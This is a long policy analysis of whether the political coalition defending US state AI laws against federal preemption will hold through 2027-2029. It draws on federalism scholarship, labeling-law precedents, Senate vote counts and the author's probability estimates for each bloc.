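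Heather Gerken, a Yale law professor, has made the case for federalism to the left, which has long associated state power with slavery and segregation. Her *A New Progressive Federalism* argues that people who are a minority in the country can be a majority in a state or city, where they can govern as well as protest. She calls this "dissenting by deciding." When San Francisco and Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples, opponents could no longer ignore the issue, and the predicted riots didn't happen. A state decision also puts the burden of acting on national politicians who want to undo it, as California's SB 53 does now.

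After Trump's first election, Gerken and Revesz turned the argument into a "user's guide" for Democrats in *Progressive Federalism*. They called federalism a neutral tool and said conservatives could use the same guide if they lost in 2020. They also welcomed what they call spillovers, the effects of one state's rules on people elsewhere, because these force the other party to negotiate. Opponents of California's AI laws complain about the same kind of effects.

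Much of their advice relies on states refusing to help the federal government, which has fewer than three million civilian employees, compared with more than 14 million in state and local government. That tactic works for marijuana and immigration, where *Printz* protects it. It would do little for a state AI law that Congress had preempted, because a developer could raise the federal law as a defense in court.

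Gerken and Revesz also concede that earlier calls for progressive federalism had little effect once a Democrat was in the White House. Most progressives turned to Washington, and Democrats lost 27 state legislative chambers after 2008. Their account supports Bulman-Pozen's prediction that federalism's defenders alternate, and it shows how quickly they abandon it.

### Does anyone mean it?

Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin have argued for thirty years that Americans take federalism too seriously. In a 1994 article quoted in Ballotpedia's *Arguments opposed to federalism*, they called federalism "America's neurosis," a habit left over from the way Britain ran its colonies. Feeley's *The Political Theory of Federalism* (2012) distinguishes federalism from decentralization. Under federalism, the states hold some powers that the national government cannot take away, whereas under decentralization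 the national government leaves matters to the states when that suits it. He thinks the United States now has only decentralization, and that state powers exist "at the sufferance of the national government."

His example is the death penalty, which 34 states then had and 16 had abolished. Congress or the Supreme Court could have settled the question nationally, but the country was divided, so many politicians found it convenient to let the states decide. On this view, politicians usually appeal to state authority to avoid a policy fight or to win one, and the states keep their power only until a national majority agrees on a policy.

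Feeley's theory probably doesn't fully account for how hard it is to pass a federal law. It seems to imply that state AI laws won't last long, since most Americans already want more regulation of AI. But large majorities have supported background checks on all gun sales for years, and a Senate bill to expand them still failed in 2013 because it got 54 votes and needed 60. States can keep a power long after the public has made up its mind if Congress does not act.

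Seidman (2013), a law professor at Georgetown, is just as skeptical about motives in *Depoliticizing Federalism*. He offered to buy lunch for anyone who could name one American who liked the Affordable Care Act as policy but had regretfully concluded that it was unconstitutional. Nobody had claimed the lunch when he published. On other subjects, some people do reach constitutional conclusions that go against their policy preferences, as Justice O'Connor did on medical marijuana, but she did not have to run for election.

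Unlike most critics, Seidman does not think people who switch sides are unprincipled. The historian Arthur Schlesinger praised Andrew Jackson for defending the states but supported a strong federal government in his own time. Schlesinger believed that a wealthy elite ran Washington in Jackson's day, and that by the mid-twentieth century it was the federal government that promoted economic and racial equality. His principle was about whom government served, and he applied it consistently.

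The same defense applies to AI safety groups that accepted a federal ceiling in July 2026. They may be very committed, but their commitment is to preventing disasters, so the states can count on them only while the states offer the best rules.

Courts are unlikely to make up for a shortage of principled members. Rubin (2015), in *Federalism as a Problem of Governance, Not of Doctrinal Warfare*, agrees with Gerken that politics will settle the relationship between Washington and the states, and thinks the Supreme Court's rulings for the states only "nibble at the edges" of federal authority. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why we need enforceable constitutional limits on federal power* argues against Gerken that dissenting states need judges to protect them. This disagreement matters less for AI than for most subjects, because almost everyone accepts that Congress may regulate AI developers and override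 state rules when it does.

### Which power does the losing party defend?

Bulman-Pozen's argument has a gap when applied to AI. The coalition mainly wants to protect a state's power to be stricter than Washington. Democrats defend that power when out of office, but Republicans out of office have more often defended a state's power to refuse to enforce a federal rule or to have a looser one. Republicans opposed stricter state rules on concealed guns under Obama and on cars under Biden.

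Suppose a Democratic Congress and president wrote California's AI rules into federal law and barred states from going further. Democrats in Sacramento would lose a power they had no immediate wish to use. On Bulman-Pozen's account, Republicans, being out of power in Washington, should defend the states, but they would have no stricter rules of their own to protect. They might well defend Texas's right to have weaker ones. States could then lose the power to exceed the federal rule with hardly anyone objecting, because the governing party wanted the same rule at both levels.

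Some Republican-led states do have strict AI laws on children's safety and the use of people's voices and images. Recent federal proposals have mostly left those subjects alone, so these states might not feel threatened either.

Balls & Strikes' *Progressive Federalism Is a Trap* makes a more partisan version of the complaint. It calls federalism a "one-way ratchet" that Republicans use to return issues to the states until they can impose their own policies nationally. The concealed carry votes support that description, but the Democrats' 2009 climate bill fits it too.

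Opposing Washington has also become riskier for states. *Agonistic Federalism* argues that theories like Bulman-Pozen's assume states can dissent without the federal government crushing them. In 2025, after Maine let two transgender children compete in a sporting event, the Agriculture Department cut off money for programs that feed low-income children and the administration demanded an apology from the governor. A governor who expects such retaliation may decide that an AI law is not worth the risk.

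So far the threat has been weaker on AI. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws by late June, more than three months after the deadline.

### Members who leave together

A coalition can lose members one at a time without much harm, but it is in more danger if a single event would make most of them leave.

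Suppose that 55 senators oppose a federal ceiling, and that they need 41 to block it. Ten care about state authority. The other 45 want strict AI rules, and each has a one-in-ten chance of accepting a particular federal offer. If the 45 decide separately, the coalition will lose four or five of them on average, and the chance that it loses 15 or more, leaving too few to block the ceiling, is far below one in a thousand. If all 45 follow the same party leaders or campaign groups, there is a one-in-ten chance that they all accept, leaving ten senators. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the coalition is much more likely to collapse in the second.

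Real senators fall somewhere in between. Bulman-Pozen cites an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen suggesting that their voters would not restrain them much. Liberal Democrats supported a harsh welfare program when told that Democrats backed it, and conservative Republicans supported a generous one when told that Republicans did. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI preemption, but if Cohen's result carries over, voters would tend to follow their party's senators out of the coalition.

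The AI coalition's mix of members gives it some protection, since an offer that wins over the safety groups may do nothing for the unions.

New defenders may also arrive too late to replace those who leave. The delay does little lasting harm when the next president can undo a decision, as happened with California's car standards, but a federal statute such as the one shielding gun makers from lawsuits is much harder to reverse. Alternating defenders can therefore preserve a power that politicians fight over repeatedly. When Congress can remove the power in one vote, though, it needs enough defenders every time.

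### How these coalitions usually end

Fu and Phillips-Robins compared past technologies and found that Congress usually preempts state law through a bargain. Companies accept a federal rule because they fear a growing number of state rules more. Supporters of regulation accept preemption because a national rule covers every state. The bargain is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before any is well established.

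In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had also passed labeling laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws. About half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and many thought the labels would confuse shoppers.

Food companies first sought preemption while offering almost nothing in return. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to bar state labeling requirements and leave labeling voluntary. The bill was similar to the AI moratorium the House passed ten years later. In March 2016 a similar labeling bill received only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Two days later General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because it couldn't afford separate packaging for one small state.

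A week before Vermont's deadline, the two senior members of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Republican Pat Roberts of Kansas and Democrat Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, announced a compromise. It would make disclosure compulsory but let companies use words, a symbol or a code shoppers could scan with a phone. Congress passed it in July, and Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont began enforcing its own law.

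The companies gained a single national rule and did not have to print a plain statement on the package. They also gained time, because the ban on state labels began immediately while the federal requirement became compulsory only in January 2022. Supporters of labeling gained disclosure in all fifty states, including many that would never have required it themselves. In exchange, they gave up Vermont's clearer label and the chance to win a better one in another state. Both of Vermont's senators voted against the deal. Besides ending the state law, the deal ended the coalition, because the Organic Trade Association backed it and other labeling groups denounced it.

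Supporters of regulation did better on nutrition labels. In the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. The George H. W. Bush administration was skeptical, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress passed tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and Bush signed them into law in 1990. The law gave companies uniform rules and required a detailed label on most packaged food. The outcome was probably better for consumers partly because many states were acting at once, whereas Vermont was nearly alone, and partly because the case for the labels was stronger.

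These examples may make bargains look more common than they are, since Fu and Phillips-Robins studied cases where Congress acted. In 2022, a House committee approved a federal privacy bill with preemption 53 to 2, and both sides had largely agreed on the trade. But the bill never reached the floor, in part because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's well-established privacy law.

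In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought a bargain on AI was not yet likely, because the feared conflicts between laws had not arrived. New York and Illinois have since joined California in regulating the largest developers, but the three laws are similar, so AI companies have less reason to seek preemption than food manufacturers did. The industry also disagrees about how much preemption it wants. Jung quotes Anthropic as arguing that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve ambiguity in favor of the states. Even so, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was recognizably the usual bargain.

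### What could hold the members in place

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, so nobody has to choose between a strict rule and state power, and people with a policy motive have no reason to leave the coalition. Floors can also last. The federal medical privacy rules have let states be stricter for more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties. But companies gain little from a floor, which makes the usual bargain hard to strike.

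A federal floor also needs explicit wording to guard against implied preemption. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary best practices, and Jung thinks agencies could then occupy the whole field and displace state laws. Voluntary guidance seems unlikely to have that effect, but a sentence preserving stricter state laws would remove most of the doubt.

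An expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, means a ceiling's supporters must win another vote to keep it. Opponents can then end it by blocking renewal, which 41 senators can usually do, instead of having to pass a repeal.

The record of expiry dates on federal limits to state power is still discouraging. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it stopped states from regulating parts of the credit reporting business until January 2004, then made that permanent a few weeks before it would have ended. Consumers got some benefits in return, including a free credit report every year. An expiry date therefore seems less likely to return power to the states than to give their defenders a second chance to bargain, and they will get good terms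 only if the coalition still exists when the date arrives.

Attorneys general and legislatures have an institutional motive to protect their own powers. That motive should outlast a change of party in Washington, but it does not always unite the states. *Redefining Federalism* (2012), which examined the court briefs of state attorneys general, warns that the fifty states "almost never speak together in one voice." They came close in 2004, when a federal agency barred states from applying their laws against abusive mortgages to national banks. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, later recalled that all fifty attorneys general had fought the rules. They were defending their power to bring cases they wanted to bring, and the Supreme Court restored some of that power in 2009.

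But protecting an office is different from respecting the line between state and federal power. Governing reported on a paper by Michael Greve, then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that accused every level of government of cheating at federalism. His main example was the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s, in which attorneys general went beyond state business and regulated a national industry through the courts. The suits produced a $246 billion settlement and nationwide rules that Congress had not written.

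Coalition members who defend state authority for instrumental reasons are easier to win over with concessions than principled defenders. An attorney general who wants to bring cases might accept a federal AI ceiling if the law let states enforce it, as the federal nutrition labeling law did. State legislators would have less reason to agree, because they would lose the power to write the rules and gain nothing from state enforcement. A ceiling with state enforcement could therefore split two groups that have so far worked together.

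Laws can change the politics that follow them, which political scientists call policy feedback. A law can create its own supporters by giving people money, jobs or legal rights that they will later defend, and it can change people's ideas about what government ought to do. The medical marijuana rider benefited from both effects as patients, businesses and new habits accumulated. Preemption can cut this process short, as it did with Vermont's label, which had four weeks to become familiar.

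There is little evidence on how preemption affects later politics. SoRelle and Fullerton (2024), in *The policy feedback effects of preemption*, note that nobody had studied the question systematically. They offer a framework and apply it to two cases, federal preemption of state consumer finance laws and state preemption of local rules against gender identity discrimination. Two illustrative cases cannot show how large the effects usually are.

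State AI laws differ greatly in how many people would object to losing them. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools protects people who can picture themselves as victims, and Tennessee's law on voice copying has the music industry's support. The laws on large developers mostly produce safety plans and incident reports that few voters will read. Illinois's required audits may create a small profession with an interest in keeping them, but its members would do just as well under a federal audit rule. Recent federal bills would override the laws on developers, which have the fewest people to defend them, and have mostly spared the laws most likely to build loyal supporters.

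## What would a change of power in Washington do to the AI coalition?

Whether Congress overrides the state laws on AI developers in the next two years depends partly on the party balance set by the November 2026 election. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). They also won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (ABC News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*).

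### The votes in 2027 and 2028

| Task | Votes needed | Who must cross over |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on a Democratic bill in the Senate | 60 | 4 Republicans |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 Republicans |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 32 Republicans |
| End debate on a Republican ceiling in the Senate | 60 | 16 Democrats |

(The figures assume that every member votes and that nobody else leaves their party's side.)

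Defenders of state AI laws will be much safer than they were in 2025. They need 41 senators to block a federal ceiling on state laws, so they could lose 15 Democrats and still win without any Republicans. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills come to a vote. With 44 seats, Republicans will lack the simple majority needed for the budget procedure they used for the 2025 moratorium.

Passing a federal floor will be much harder than blocking a ceiling. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. If he vetoed a floor, overriding him would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and 32 House Republicans. The SAFE AI Act, which would set a floor, has one Republican among its three original sponsors.

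Democrats may not stay united either. According to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026), they won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and those senators will answer to voters who usually elect Republicans. For every Democrat who votes against a floor, its supporters will need one more Republican vote.

The 60-vote rule helps the coalition block a Republican ceiling on state AI laws, but it also gives Democrats a reason to offer one. Any federal AI law they write needs at least four Republican senators and probably Trump's signature, and a ceiling is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute), hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress toward light federal rules. That threat could also push Democrats to give up the states'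 power to exceed federal rules in order to keep those rules strict.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. But such a bill is a compromise among many people, and members of either party could insert a ceiling late in the negotiations.

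### Estimates for each part of the coalition

Each range below is the author's judgment of the chance that most of a bloc's current members would publicly oppose a ceiling if Congress seriously considered one.

In the first three columns, the ceiling would resemble the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, with federal rules about as strict as California's. In the last column, a better offer comes in 2027 or 2028. Its federal rules on catastrophic risk would be stricter than any state's, and its ceiling would cover only that subject.

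| Bloc | Democratic Congress, Trump president (2027–28) | Democratic president and Congress (from 2029) | New Republican president (from 2029) | Strict federal law in exchange for a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Congress | 85–95% | 40–65% | 90–95% | 35–60% |
| Populist Republicans in Congress | 35–55% | 40–65% | 20–40% | 25–45% |
| Democratic attorneys general | 90–95% | 60–80% | 90–95% | 60–80% |
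| Republican attorneys general | 50–70% | 45–65% | 40–60% | 35–55% |
| Republican governors | 15–35% | 45–70% | 15–35% | 20–40% |
| State legislators' organizations | 85–95% | 75–90% | 80–90% | 70–85% |
| Child-safety groups | 65–85% | 50–70% | 65–85% | 25–45% |
| Unions and privacy groups | 90–95% | 65–85% | 90–95% | 60–80% |
| AI safety groups | 75–90% | 50–70% | 75–90% | 20–40% |

**Democrats in Congress.** The figures under a Republican president are high because Democrats have nearly always resisted ceilings that Republicans wrote. The estimate for a Democratic president starts from the 57 percent of past preemption enacted under Democratic Houses that took the form of floors. It falls a little because Democrats voted in 2009 to suspend state emissions markets in favor of a federal one, and rises a little because both Democratic proposals since the election would set floors. The evidence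 on a strict law is that three Democrats sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, which includes a ceiling, while the party's AI commission and the unions had rejected the June draft. That is thin evidence about more than 300 members of Congress, so the range is wide.

**Populist Republicans.** Blackburn's move from fighting the moratorium to drafting a federal replacement is evidence against this bloc's durability, and Maloy's move in the other direction is evidence for it, but each is a single case. These Republicans would probably find a new Republican president harder to resist than Trump in his last two years, because they would expect to work with the new president for longer. Under a Democratic president they would have a partisan reason to defend the states, but the votes on guns and the lawsuits over cars show that Republicans out of power can still prefer a federal ceiling to strict state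 rules.

**Attorneys general.** Ten of the fifteen Republican offices that opposed the moratorium in May 2025 did so again after Trump endorsed preemption, which is the basis for the 50 to 70 percent estimate. The later figures are lower because seven of those ten had also sued to end California's authority over cars, and a Democratic ceiling modeled on California's AI law would restrict California more than Ohio. Democratic attorneys general held firm on cars when Washington weakened its rules, but California deferred to Obama's national standard once it was strict enough. Their figures therefore also drop in the two columns where Democrats write the law or the rules are strict.

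Seventeen Republican governors signed the June 2025 letter, but Duball named only two who publicly opposed preemption that November, after Trump had endorsed it. Others may have objected privately, but that would not stop a bill.

**State legislators' organizations** have the steadiest estimates because a federal ceiling takes power from state legislators whichever party writes it and however strict it is. The estimates are still below certainty because Republican legislators signed the November 2025 letter at a much lower rate than Democrats, and Republican legislators in Utah dropped their own bill when the White House objected.

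Safety groups reacted more warmly to the July bill than to the June draft, which is the most direct evidence available for any bloc in the coalition. Child-safety groups would have less reason to fight a ceiling that left their laws alone. Unions and privacy groups would gain little from a law on catastrophic risk, but they might go along with a Democratic president whose other priorities they shared.

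The rows are not independent. If Democratic leaders, safety groups and a Democratic president all supported one bill, unions would face far more pressure than any one of them could apply alone. Multiplying the percentages would therefore make collapse look much less likely than it is.

### From blocs to laws

A bloc can oppose a ceiling on state laws about AI developers and lose, or leave the coalition without a ceiling passing. The chance that Congress enacts a ceiling therefore needs separate estimates, which are also the author's judgment.

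Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that Democratic leaders allow a vote in 2027 or 2028 on a bill containing a ceiling on state rules, either in exchange for strict federal rules or as part of a must-pass bill. Such a bill might have a 60 percent chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, since most Republicans would like the ceiling and leaders rarely bring up a bargain without counting votes first. There might then be a 60 percent chance that Trump signs it, because he wants preemption but dislikes mandatory rules. Multiplying the three gives a 9 percent chance that a ceiling becomes law this way, and a fair range is 5 to 15 percent.

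In the first two years of a Democratic president with a Democratic Congress, there is perhaps an even chance of a major federal law on AI developers, and a 35 percent chance that such a law would include a ceiling. The chance of a law with a ceiling is therefore about 18 percent, with a range of 10 to 25 percent. Democrats would still need Republican votes unless they won 60 Senate seats or abolished the 60-vote rule, and a ceiling would still be the natural concession to offer in return.

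A new Republican president would first need a friendlier Senate. Republicans would have to gain six seats to reach a tie that their vice president could break. If a Republican win brings a 35 percent chance of such a Senate, and the chance of a ceiling is 25 percent with one and 5 percent without, then the overall chance of a ceiling after a Republican win is 12 percent, with a range of 5 to 20. The 25 percent figure is not higher because Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and still lost the moratorium by 99 to 1.

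A Democratic government appears to threaten state authority over AI developers at least as much as a Republican one, mainly because Democrats are more likely to want a federal law at all. The ranges overlap, however, so the ordering is only weakly supported.

### Outside forecasts

Prediction markets offer some comparison, though most are tiny. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a play-money market on whether a federal law would preempt state AI regulation, stood at 38 percent in November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to pass preemption through the defense bill. By March 2026 it had fallen to 24 percent, with 13 traders. Even narrow preemption counted, so the July FRONTIER Act would have qualified. With that bill stuck in committee and a month left, the probability is now close to zero.

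Two longer-range Manifold questions have attracted even less interest. In December 2025, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* gave a 34 percent chance of a broad moratorium being in place before 2030, based on bets by five people. That looks too high after an election that gave Democrats 56 Senate seats, although large funding penalties and some court rulings also counted as a moratorium. *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50 percent in April 2026 with only one trader, so it is uninformative.

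Polymarket, where people bet real money, had more trading on a related question. According to *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026), bettors gave a federal AI safety bill a 13 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026, with about $99,000 traded. That market concerned regulation, not preemption, but the two are connected. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has rarely preempted state law without putting federal rules in its place.

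Researchers who follow the negotiations have also expected little to pass. During the fight over the defense bill, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* judged that the most likely result was no deal, because polarization makes all legislation harder and there might be no bargain that satisfies both industry and the other interest groups. That forecast has held for a year. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Mills thinks legislation in general is more likely, and told Reuters that its probability was "much higher than people anticipate," partly because of what Congress might do after a crisis.

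Courts could alter the coalition's prospects without any action by Congress. State of AI, an annual report on the field, predicted that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued the order in December 2025, but as of July 2026 the Court had not ruled on it.

### How AI could become a party issue

The estimates for Republicans assume that a Republican official can still support strict AI rules without seeming disloyal, as was easy in the early years. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) covers state AI policy between 2019 and 2022, when legislatures considered about 150 AI bills and several passed with broad support from both parties.

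The researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded. They combined the answers with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both methods found bipartisan support, including for some kinds of regulation that one might expect to divide the parties. AI had no settled place in party politics, so legislators had few cues to follow and sponsors had some freedom in how they presented a bill. Jacobson and colleagues call one tactic "subsystem shopping," which means attaching an issue to whichever existing policy area has the friendliest politics. For instance, a sponsor could treat an algorithm that sets insurance prices as an insurance matter to avoid a fight over civil rights.

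They identify four things that can trigger partisan division: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes part of. In their account, opportunities for cooperation shrank as AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, lobbyists became better organized, and the debate moved from mild measures to disputes over tougher ones.

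The evidence for the early consensus is suggestive at best. Only about 2 percent of legislators replied to the survey, and those who did are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that died in a partisan fight. The survey also ended before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the cases go no further than that year. The study is more useful as a list of triggers to look for, and by late 2026 all four were at least partly visible.

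Politicians define the problem differently. Vice President JD Vance thinks excessive regulation could hand China the advantage (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Trahan answers that California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. An argument over China is hard to settle in committee, because each side can accuse the other of endangering the country.

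Proposed AI regulation has also become stricter. The first state laws on advanced AI mostly required developers to publish plans and report incidents. Proposals now include a power to pause models, and Trahan's office told Reuters she would pursue legislation on companies' liability for what their systems do. Michigan's new Democratic senator, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. Many Republicans who could accept a transparency rule would find it much harder to support a new federal agency.

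Data centers may do more than any other issue to tie AI to an existing partisan dispute, because they use so much power that arguments about them become arguments about electricity prices and the environment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue to them. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, has made protecting consumers from higher energy costs caused by data centers one of his priorities for 2027. Trahan counts more than 40 local measures on data centers in 10 states on Election Day, and voters chose limits in all but one. Those places probably don't all lean Democratic, so the results suggest that voters themselves aren't yet divided by party on data centers.

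Elected officials look more divided. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day at least 22 elected officials had replied on X with calls for legislation, and all but three were Democrats, according to a tally reproduced in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). Quick replies on one website are a poor sample, and it is easier to demand federal action when the other party runs the federal government, but the imbalance is still large. By late October, Democrats had begun turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

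If AI became a party issue, the author would lower the Republican estimates under a Republican president by 10 to 20 points. The Democratic estimates would barely change under a Republican president but would fall under a Democratic one, who would want a national AI law to run on.

### Money on both sides

Political spending by AI companies has worked partly against polarization. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the first large AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. Such committees aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

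A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and his company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. AI companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

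The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes his view that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Other state legislators could conclude from his defeat that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of opposition, or that it can make an obscure legislator nationally known.

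After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, industry money will be less useful for defeating supporters of state laws in elections than for influencing private negotiations over a federal bill, which are the most likely source of a ceiling on state laws.

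The industry's advertising has courted both parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA," while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Companies that want 60 Senate votes have reason to keep friends in both parties, so their money should slow polarization among politicians. The money could also weaken the coalition from inside, because a Democrat who owes a primary win to the industry is a likely candidate to be one of the 16 who could let a ceiling through.

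### What the likely candidates would do

The columns for 2029 depend on who wins the 2028 presidential election. Among Republicans, Vance and DeSantis would probably treat the states very differently. Vance belongs to an administration that sues states over AI laws, and he told European leaders in February 2025 to avoid burdensome rules. But he distrusts the largest companies. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he suggested the request felt like a "Trojan horse," since heavy regulation could protect big developers from smaller competitors. A President Vance might therefore reject the kind of federal framework that large developers would accept in exchange for a ceiling on state regulation. State laws could then survive because Republicans in Washington would not agree on a replacement.

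The estimates for a new Republican president are probably too low if that president is DeSantis, because he has defended state AI laws against Trump. But he would no longer be a governor, and he would hold the power he had asked Washington not to use.

The Democratic contenders have concentrated on what Washington should do. Newsom signed two more AI bills in September, the day after Coxon's resignation, and called on the Trump administration to regulate. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) reported that he issued an executive order later that month, during a stalemate in Washington. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, asked for immediate action "from the industry and Washington." As governors, both have an institutional reason to protect their states' laws, but either would lose that reason as president.

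Two others have proposed models that point toward federal control. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, wants AI regulated like nuclear energy or aviation, according to Beeton. Ro Khanna, the California representative, wants a federal agency along those lines, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. States have almost no say over nuclear or aviation safety. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had taken over nuclear safety entirely, leaving states to decide economic questions such as whether they need a plant.

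None of these proposals requires a ceiling, so Congress could create an agency and preserve stricter state laws, as it did for water pollution. But a Democratic president who campaigned on a nuclear-style regulator would be inclined to make the agency's decisions final, which is one reason the estimate for Democrats under their own president is as low as 40 percent. Khanna also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. He has since moved toward much stricter rules but still looks to Washington to write them.

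### What to watch in 2027

Any one event in the table should move the relevant estimates by about five to ten points. Several events in the same direction would justify a larger change.

| Bloc | Evidence that should raise the estimates | Evidence that should lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Congress | Committees keep the floor in the FRONTIER Act or SAFE AI Act after Republicans offer votes for a ceiling | Leaders accept a ceiling in a defense or spending bill |
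| Populist Republicans in Congress | Several join Maloy in sponsoring a floor, or vote to override a veto | They back a White House bill once it exempts child safety |
| Democratic attorneys general | They oppose a ceiling that Democratic leaders support | They accept one in return for power to enforce the federal rules |
| Republican attorneys general | Ten or more sign a new letter against a ceiling | Fewer than five sign |
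| Republican governors | A group of them writes to Congress again while Trump supports preemption | They stay silent, or ask for a single federal standard |
| State legislators' organizations | NCSL opposes a Democratic ceiling as firmly as it opposed the moratorium | It turns neutral after winning exceptions |
| Child-safety groups | They fight a ceiling that leaves their own laws alone | They endorse such a bill |
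| Unions and privacy groups | They oppose a strict law because of its ceiling | They trade their opposition for protections at work or for personal data |
| AI safety groups | Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation reject a stricter version of the July bill | Both endorse it |

If Democrats passed a floor and Trump vetoed it, the override vote would be especially informative, because it would show how many Republicans support state power against their own president on a bill that also sets strict rules. Even 15 House Republican votes to override, far short of the 32 needed, would be a good reason to raise the estimates for that bloc.

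Newsom and DeSantis will also leave office in January 2027, and both may run for president. If one of them started calling for a single national standard while the other went on defending the states, it would show how much each man's position had depended on being governor.

A serious AI incident is the condition most likely to change many estimates at once. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition to regulation. Such a crisis would probably not help the states, because Congress would be in a hurry, the public would want a national response, and companies would ask for one set of rules in exchange for their cooperation. The table's last column covers these circumstances, and the estimates for most blocs are lower there.

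### Why AI may not follow the older cases

The cases of cars, marijuana and guns suggest that most politicians will back whichever government gives them the policy they want. Each party's preferences were fairly well known by the time of the main fights over cars and guns, but on AI they are still forming, particularly among Republicans. Most Republican voters think the government has done too little, while their president opposes mandatory rules. If Republican politicians followed those voters, some would stay in the coalition because they want the policy, and the table would underestimate Republican support. It would overestimate that support if voters came to agree with the president instead.

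AI may also change faster than the politics around it. Supporters of medical marijuana needed 11 years to get their rider through the House, but the drug didn't change in that time. Trahan is already revising a bill she introduced in July, partly because of the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A federal rule that is stricter than any state's in 2027 may be out of date by 2029, and a federal ceiling would stop states from correcting it. Safety groups that would take the bargain today have more to lose from a permanent ceiling than the supporters of food labels did.

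States are also raising the standard a federal deal would have to meet. California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with leading AI developers, Trahan writes, and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Each stricter state law makes it harder for Congress to offer something better, so the last column would apply less often. Each one also gives developers more reason to want a single federal rule and to accept stricter terms to get it.
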